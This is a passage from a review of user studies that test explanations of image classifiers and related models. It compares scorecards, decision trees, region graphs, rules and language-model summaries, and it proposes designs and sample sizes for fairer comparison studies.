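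The results for CRAFT conflict with those from its own study. On huskies and wolves, it scored 1.53 in that study but 0.89 in this one, where people did worse with it than without it. The two studies used different platforms and different amounts of training, but the display may have mattered more. To make the comparison fair, Geng and colleagues showed all three methods as boxes on the photographs. CRAFT's designers had used example crops and heatmaps to show what each concept was, and boxes leave out much of that information. The comparison therefore supports VisionLogic's choice of regions over CRAFT's, but it doesn't establish that VisionLogic is better than CRAFT in its original form. In both studies, the researchers' own method scored best.

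The shared display also means that the study did not test the logical rules. Participants saw boxes and the network's answers, but no predicates, thresholds or rule. The selected image regions helped them, but they had to work out the rule themselves. A box around snow immediately reveals a bias towards the background, but boxes work less well for the foxes, because a box around an ear, like a heatmap, doesn't show what is special about the ear.

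### Adding up points for parts of a beagle

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) shows people a scorecard that explains a vision transformer's decision about one class. The method assigns each small region of an image to the closest of a set of learned prototypes. Regions with the same prototype form a component, such as a beagle's ears. AtomEx learns the prototypes by training a surrogate network to reproduce the transformer's decisions from maps of the components alone. It then replaces the surrogate with the scorecard.

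A component earns its points if it covers a large enough share of the image, and the card accepts the image if the total is high enough. The card for "beagle" requires six points. The last two columns show how much of two photographs each component covers, with the points it earns:

| Component | Points available | Share needed | Beagle | Black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the head | 5 | 0.64% | 5.23% (5) | 0.03% (0) |
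| Paws and legs | 2 | 0.86% | 1.34% (2) | 0.13% (0) |
| Muzzle and face | 2 | 4.82% | 4.21% (0) | 0.19% (0) |
| Ears | 2 | 0.67% | 4.66% (2) | 10.84% (2) |
| Neck and back | 2 | 1.28% | 4.62% (2) | 1.28% (2) |
| Total | | | 11 | 4 |

The card amounts to a short logical rule. An image counts as a beagle if it has the top of the head and at least one of the other four components, or at least three of the other four without the head. The second condition is an M-of-N rule. The researchers named each component by looking at its regions, and the names can be misleading. The black dog has a head, but its head doesn't look enough like the ones the component represents.

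Across 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the cards had a balanced fidelity of 98.4%, which is the average of their agreement with the transformer on images it assigns to the class and on images it does not. Most of the images it did not assign to the class were easy because they showed something unrelated. On images from the five most similar classes, the cards rejected only 62% of those that the transformer rejected, and the beagle cards only 16%. These cards count only evidence in favour of a class. A version that can also subtract points raised the beagle figure to 31%.

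Tredowicz and colleagues also edited the images by replacing the pixels of one component with pixels from another image. For comparison, they replaced an area of the same shape elsewhere. Removing a component that counted towards the class lowered the transformer's lead for that class about twice as much as the comparison edit did, so the components contain relevant evidence on average. But when such an edit changed the transformer's decision, the surrogate network's decision changed in only 2% to 4% of cases, and the cards' decisions rarely changed either.

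So a rule can agree with a model on nearly all ordinary photographs and still be almost useless for predicting what would change the model's decision. One possible reason, suggested by the beagle card, is that an image can have more points than it needs. The beagle has 11 and needs six, so it would still have enough without the top of its head, whatever the transformer decided. Tredowicz and colleagues therefore say that the cards are not verified causal accounts.

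### Following a card that is wrong

For the user study, 30 volunteers filled in an online form about three models, which detected prairie chickens, beagles and school buses. The form never named these classes. For each model, participants studied the scorecard and six solved examples, with the components in colour and the points added up. They then predicted whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" for each of eight new photographs. They could look back at the scorecard and had no time limit.

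Participants agreed with the model on 60.4% of the 24 photographs. The model answered "yes" to half of them, so guessing would have given 50%. Someone who applied the cards perfectly would have scored 87.5%, so most of the shortfall came from difficulty in applying the cards rather than errors in them. Participants had to recognise unnamed components and estimate their areas. In the beagle photograph, the muzzle covers 4.21% of the image and would have to cover 4.82% to meet the threshold, which is too small a difference to judge reliably by eye. On average, participants rated the ease of working out a model's decisions at 2.5 out of 5.

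| Kind of photograph | Number | Model | Card | Agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class itself | 9 | yes | yes | 79.3% |
| Similar class, accepted by the model | 3 | yes | yes | 63.3% |
| Similar class, accepted only by the card | 3 | no | yes | 30.0% |
| Similar class, rejected by both | 6 | no | no | 53.3% |
| Another object of the same general kind | 3 | no | no | 45.6% |

On the three photographs where the card was wrong about the model, participants agreed with the model only 30.0% of the time. The other 70.0% of their answers were "yes", matching the card. Someone who followed the card perfectly would have got all three wrong, and nothing on the card shows when its prediction will be wrong. This is a serious problem for similar classes, because the cards wrongly accept many of their images and people are most likely to want an explanation in those cases.

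Tredowicz and colleagues conclude that participants followed the scorecard instead of the model. Consistent with this, participants said "yes" to only 46.7% of the similar photographs that the scorecard rejected. But three photographs are very few, and participants tended to say "yes", doing so for 64.9% of all the photographs. They may also have compared the new photographs with the six examples and accepted whatever looked similar, without adding up points. The study had no group that saw the examples and the model's answers but no scorecard, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.

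## What the user studies measured and how far they can be compared

Several gaps make the results of user studies in this field hard to combine, including AtomEx's lack of a comparison group. People predicted what a model would do in the upper five of the table's nine studies, and rated or ranked explanations in the lower four. Earlier sections described all of these studies except the ranking of filters in *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2021).

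| Study | Representation | Participants | Task | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Heatmaps | 64 people with a technical background | Predict whether the CNN detects an animal in a new photograph | No heatmaps | 60.7% correct, against 55.1% |
| Shitole and colleagues | Graph of image regions | 60 engineering students | Predict which of two partly covered copies gets the higher confidence | Two kinds of heatmap | 86% correct, against 54% and 53% |
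| TreeICE | Decision tree over concepts | 70 people online | Predict which of four bird species the CNN chooses | Weighted sums of concepts | 74.7% correct, against 62.8% |
| VisionLogic | Boxes around regions | 465 people online | Predict the model's answer for new photographs | No explanation, ACE, CRAFT | Significantly better than no explanation on one task of three |
| AtomEx | Scorecard of components | 30 volunteers | Predict "yes" or "no" for a class without a name | Nothing | 60.4% agreement with the model |
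| Granular Concept Circuits | Graph of filters | 33 people | Rate the circuits | Visual Concept Connectome | 70% found the concepts more meaningful and diverse |
| Comprehensible CNN | Regions where single filters respond | 20 volunteers | Rank four pictures | Three other networks | Mean rank of 1.88, against 2.21 to 3.18 |
| CoReX | Spatial rules in words, with heatmaps | 4 bird experts | Rank explanations by usefulness | Heatmaps alone, words alone, species descriptions | Combination above heatmaps or words alone |
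| LLEXICORP | Written summaries | 21 volunteers | Rate the summaries | Nothing | 75% agreement that they were helpful |

The percentages for the prediction tasks are not on a common scale, because guessing earns more in some tasks than in others. A guess between two answers is right half of the time, and a guess among TreeICE's four species a quarter of the time. One way to allow for this is to divide the points gained over guessing by the points available:

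(score − guessing)/(1 − guessing)

This gives 0.72 for the region graphs, 0.66 for the decision trees and 0.21 for the scorecards. The gap between region graphs and trees shrinks from 11 points to six. The formula doesn't make the tasks equally difficult, though, and it isn't always clear what counts as guessing. In the heatmap study, both groups did better than they would have by answering at random, but worse than they would have by always answering "yes".

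Only two of the nine studies, those of region graphs and TreeICE, used a prediction task to compare a graph or tree with another form of explanation. The results of both favoured the graph or tree. VisionLogic's study did not test its logical rules.

### Twenty volunteers rank four networks

The Comprehensible CNN has an additional layer of filters, each trained to match a phrase from written descriptions of the images, such as "red leg" or "green head". One part of the training loss rewards a filter for responding when its phrase is in the description and not otherwise. Another part compares the filter's response with all the phrases and penalises the filter if a wrong phrase fits about as well as the right one. Without this second part, the "red leg" filter also responded to white patches, because most of the training images with red legs had white patches too. The network adds up the filters'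 contributions to get its class scores, so it can explain a classification as painted bunting by the contributions of "green and yellow wing" (61%) and "blue head" (36%).

For their user study, Wickramanayake and colleagues picked 40 bird photographs at random. They ran each one through their own network and three others, and marked the region where each network's most active filter responded. The other three were ProtoPNet, which compares images with learned prototypes; InterpCNN, an earlier network from Quanshi Zhang's group that ties filters to object parts; and CAM, which uses an averaging layer to produce heatmaps. The volunteers all had a bachelor's degree and were 30 years old on average. They saw the four marked pictures in random order beside a diagram of a bird's body parts, without knowing which network each picture came from. They gave rank 1 to the picture that was most comprehensible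 and best located a body part.

The mean ranks were 1.88 for the Comprehensible CNN, 2.21 for ProtoPNet, 2.74 for InterpCNN and 3.18 for CAM. Subtracting 1 from a mean rank gives the average number of rivals placed higher. For the Comprehensible CNN, this is 0.88 out of three, so people preferred it to a rival about 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for ProtoPNet, 42% for InterpCNN and 27% for CAM.

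Because the volunteers didn't know which network was which, this is reasonable evidence that they found the regions from the Comprehensible CNN easier to match to body parts. It doesn't show that the regions were good, since the best of four pictures can still be poor. The criterion also suited the Comprehensible CNN, which had learned from phrases about body parts. The paper reports no measure of how much the volunteers disagreed.

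The ranking also doesn't test most of what makes this network's explanations distinctive. The volunteers judged regions, not the phrases attached to them, so the ranking can't reveal wrong phrases. In a separate automatic test on the same collection of birds, only 81.7% of the associations between filters and phrases were correct. The volunteers also didn't see how much each filter contributed to the answer, and the most active filter may not be the one that most influences the class score.

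Finally, the four pictures came from four networks whose accuracies ranged from 78.4% for InterpCNN to 90.6% for the Comprehensible CNN. The study therefore compared networks and their explanations together. Someone who wants to explain a network already in use can't tell from it which explanation to choose.

### Participants, questions and effort

Apart from the four bird experts who judged CoReX, the participants in the nine studies were students, volunteers or online workers. People who know the subject can often answer from that knowledge, so a study has to separate what they already knew from what they have learned about the network. AtomEx's form did this by hiding the class names. That works for volunteers, but a doctor or ornithologist who uses a classifier will normally know what it is classifying. None of the studies gave the same explanations to experts and lay people and compared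 the results.

Another difference is that the questions about region graphs concerned the same photograph as the graph, while those in the heatmap study concerned new photographs. The scores of 86% and 60.7% therefore measure different abilities.

Higher scores took more time with the region graphs but not with TreeICE's trees.

Studies need to measure effort and confidence separately from accuracy because they can change while accuracy stays the same. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked 455 people to complete tasks with heatmaps in three colour schemes. People with visual impairments performed about as well as the others but reported different levels of confidence and effort. A colour scheme designed for accessibility did not close these gaps and sometimes widened them.

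Overall, the participants were 73% confident but only 51.4% accurate. They were right in 69.6% of the cases where the correct answer was positive and 33.2% of those where it was negative. The average of these two figures equals the overall accuracy, which suggests that both kinds of case were equally common and that guessing would have scored 50%. If Labarta and colleagues had asked only about confidence, the heatmaps would have looked much more useful than they were.

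### How often researchers test symbolic explanations on people

Many papers on symbolic explanations have no user study. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies of symbolic methods for explaining deep learning, published between January 2017 and June 2025. In 79 of them, researchers extracted rules, trees or other symbolic explanations from trained networks, in 71 they used symbolic knowledge during training, and in 123 they built symbolic reasoning into the model. The review calls studies with human subjects "scarce" and "comparatively rare" but does not say how many there were.

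The review covers text, robotics and medical data as well as images, so it isn't specific to CNNs. It may also miss some user studies, because Stan and colleagues limited their search to highly ranked AI journals and a list of conferences that includes none on human-computer interaction, where researchers often publish such studies. They report that their general conclusions stayed the same without this filter. The review includes the paper from Zhang's group on a decision tree of object parts, in which the only human participants labelled filters.

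Although few tests exist, Stan and colleagues list better interpretability as a benefit of symbolic explanations, because people readily understand rules, logic and concepts. But they later note that a tree ten levels deep could overwhelm a layperson. They cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven chunks of information in working memory, and suggest grouping related conditions into larger concepts. ERIC's programs for road scenes would need a lot of this grouping.

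They also cite an experiment with 3,800 people in which those who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. AtomEx's participants made a related mistake when they followed a scorecard that was wrong about the model. An explanation can be easy to follow and still make people worse at noticing errors. Researchers can detect this only if they test people on cases where the model or the explanation is wrong.

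### Is a graph or a rule easier to understand?

None of the nine studies showed one group a graph and another group a rule to explain the same CNN. TreeICE comes closest, but it compared a tree with weighted sums. The nearest comparisons of graphs and text involve other kinds of model.

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. The method finds representative nodes for each class. For each representative, a language model writes a short program that separates similar nodes from other nodes. The language model then corrects the program where its output differs from the network's and translates the program into a sentence. In one artificial graph, for example, a node is "not in a house" if it has at least six neighbours of the same class and few links to the others.

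Armgaan and colleagues showed 60 people five explanations, each as text and as a drawing of the relevant part of the graph, and asked which form they preferred. People chose the text in 200 of 300 answers, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the drawing. For one question, the researchers deliberately used a small and simple drawing. On that question, 36 people chose the text and 24 chose the drawing, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.078). The preference for text may therefore depend partly on the size of the graph.

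This study measured only preference. Its drawings also differ from most graphs of CNNs. The input to a graph neural network is itself a graph, so a drawing of part of it is more like a crop from a photograph than a graph of concepts. A node's neighbourhood can contain hundreds of other nodes, while a concept graph from VRX has only four. Readers might have similar difficulties with a Summit graph, but the result is weak evidence about small concept graphs.

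*Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (Delarue, Bertrand and Viard, 2024) measured both preference and understanding. Its 66 participants chose a set of favourite books, received a recommendation for another book and saw three explanations of the recommendation in random order: a sentence, a graph and a chart of how much each feature had contributed. In the graph, each node was a book, similar books had similar colours, and thicker edges meant more readers in common.

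People most often ranked the graph as the form they liked best. It came first in 29 rankings, second in 24 and last in 13. But the sentence led to higher scores for what Delarue and colleagues call objective understanding (p = 0.046). The two did not differ significantly in usability (p = 0.418) or in how well people felt they understood the recommendation.

The measure of understanding is weaker than its name suggests. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about how the system worked. One was that the system had recommended the book because it was similar to the books they had chosen. Participants given the text explanation could read exactly that, with three of those books named, whereas those given the graph had to infer it from colours and edges. The text therefore nearly contained the answer, as the region graphs had.

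The 23 people who considered themselves AI experts scored higher with the sentence than with the graph and found it more usable. Delarue and colleagues found no such difference among the 11 non-experts, but that group is too small to show that the two forms work equally well for beginners. In earlier interviews with 12 people, non-experts tended to ignore the edges and look for authors or genres they knew.

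In an experiment described in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (Dorsch and Moll, 2024), people predicted incomes with the help of a model. They were told how a change to one attribute, such as marital status, would affect the model's confidence, and they performed slightly better when this information came as a chart than as text. The result is a reason not to assume that text is always easier than pictures, although a chart is not a graph of nodes and edges.

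Whether a graph or a rule works better probably depends on the question. Delarue and colleagues cite research in which drawings of nodes and edges worked better than tables for small graphs and for tracing paths, but worse for some other tasks. None of the studies above tested whether this carries over to CNNs. If it does, a graph would suit a question such as which earlier filters feed a car detector, and a rule would suit a question such as whether a picture with a wheel and no window counts as a car.

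### Conflicting results for if-then rules

The evidence on whether rules help people predict a model's answers is also inconsistent. The best-known case concerns Anchors, if-then rules that explain single predictions. An Anchor gives conditions under which the model's answer almost always stays the same. For a model that classifies the tone of reviews, an Anchor might be "if the text contains 'excellent', then positive".

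Dorsch and Moll compare two studies of Anchors. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed the method, found that people predicted a model's behaviour more accurately with Anchors than with LIME, which shows how much each feature contributes. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal found that Anchors did not significantly improve people's predictions of answers for new inputs. LIME worked best for tables of data in their study.

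Hase and Bansal also tested altered inputs, for which Anchors are poorly suited because a rule that gives sufficient conditions can't be used to predict what happens when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a CNN's rule might be "if there is a wheel and a headlight, then car". If someone covers the headlight, the CNN may still recognise the car from its windows, so it is a logical mistake to expect the answer to change. The mistake is easy to make, and the same is true with a single root of a region graph or a list of features from VisionLogic.

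This doesn't explain the conflict over new inputs. Dorsch and Moll suggest that the conflict arose from how the rules were displayed, because Ribeiro and colleagues labelled the "if" and "then" parts clearly while Hase and Bansal used a more technical format. They also point out that Hase and Bansal's participants had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, which may have helped them read LIME's charts. Both suggestions are plausible. Testing the first would require giving two groups the same rules in different formats.

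Coverage, the share of inputs a rule applies to, could also affect the results. If an Anchor applies to 10% of the test inputs and people are right 60% of the time without it, using it perfectly raises their score to 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%. A study with more inputs that match the rules would find a larger benefit, even if the rules were no easier to understand. Decision trees avoid this problem because every input reaches a leaf and gets an answer.

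### Having a language model explain the filters

LLEXICORP, the 2025 system from Kůr and colleagues, is meant to spare lay users from interpreting filters, graphs or rules themselves. GPT-4o first names the five most relevant filters. It then compares each name with the highlighted part of the photograph and explains how the pattern relates to the predicted class. Finally, it combines the five explanations, without the images, into a short summary in plain language.

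One summary explains why VGG16 classified a photograph as an American chameleon. It attributes 40.62% to lizards, 21.35% to elongated shapes, 21.29% to green leaves or stems, 8.60% to scaly texture and 8.14% to circular openings, which it matches to the animal's eye. These figures total 100%, so they appear to be shares of the five filters' combined relevance. A lay reader would probably take them for shares of the whole decision, although the layer has hundreds of other filters.

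The volunteers who rated the filter names also rated these explanations. Agreement that the summaries were helpful was 75%. Only 33% of the answers agreed that a summary was more helpful than the separate descriptions, while 33% disagreed and the rest were unsure. Agreement that an explanation was useful for understanding the prediction was 92% for the most relevant filter and 56% to 58% for the others. The participants did not have to predict anything, and no comparison group saw a different kind of explanation.

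Ratings are a particularly weak test here because GPT-4o can produce a sensible reason for almost any filter. Under its instructions, it may call a filter irrelevant or a possible mistake by the CNN, but it must also check whether a concept missing from the picture often appears with what is there. When a filter for wooden sticks responded to French fries, GPT-4o explained that the shapes were similar and that fries often accompany a cheeseburger. This explanation may be correct, but it would sound just as convincing if the filter had no effect on the CNN's answer.

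In a better test, all participants would see the same photographs, heatmaps and filter names, half would also see the summaries, and everyone would predict the CNN's answers for new photographs. The test should include photographs that the CNN misclassifies, because a plausible explanation is most likely to mislead people about those. A further group could receive summaries of randomly chosen filters with invented percentages. If people rated these as highly as the real ones, their ratings would be poor evidence of how the CNN works. The researchers should also switch off the filters named in a summary and check whether the class score falls as the summary implies.

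### Designing a fair comparison

To find out whether graphs or rules are easier to use, researchers would have to keep the network, fidelity and questions the same and vary only the form of the explanation. They could present one surrogate in several forms. For example, they could draw a small decision tree over named concepts, write each of its paths as an if-then rule, and turn those rules into a graph whose edges run from the concepts through "and" and "or" nodes to the classes. All three versions give the same answer for every image, so they have the same fidelity. Any difference in people's scores beyond chance would then come from the form.

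Heatmaps don't give an answer, so researchers can't match their fidelity to that of the rules. A group that sees heatmaps can still serve as a comparison, as can a group that sees only example photographs and the network's answers. All groups should see the same examples, because examples can be useful by themselves. According to Dorsch and Moll, showing the most similar training example was the only method in Hase and Bansal's study that clearly helped people predict the effect of altering an input.

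The questions should be about new photographs whose answers don't appear in any display. For each class, half of the photographs should be ones the network assigns to that class, so that people can't score well by always giving the same answer. Some should be photographs that the network misclassifies or for which its output differs from the surrogate's. Researchers could also ask what happens if someone covers a part, and check each answer on the network itself.

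People can fail such a test because they don't recognise the concepts or because they can't work out what follows from them. Researchers could separate these problems by telling participants which concepts count as present, but only for half of the questions. If graphs and rules produced equal scores on those questions but not on the others, the difference would come from how well people recognised the concepts. Researchers should also record time and confidence for every question, and analyse lay people and experts separately.

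In all five studies in the table that compared the researchers' own method with a rival, the researchers' method did better on at least one task. This may reflect real improvements, but we would expect the same result if researchers chose tasks that suited their methods. An independent team should therefore choose the tasks.

The groups would also have to be large enough. Suppose each person answers 20 questions and gets 65% right on average. Chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and differences in ability might raise it to 13. A study would then need about 28 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 90 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 points, which was the difference between people with and without heatmaps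 in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues.
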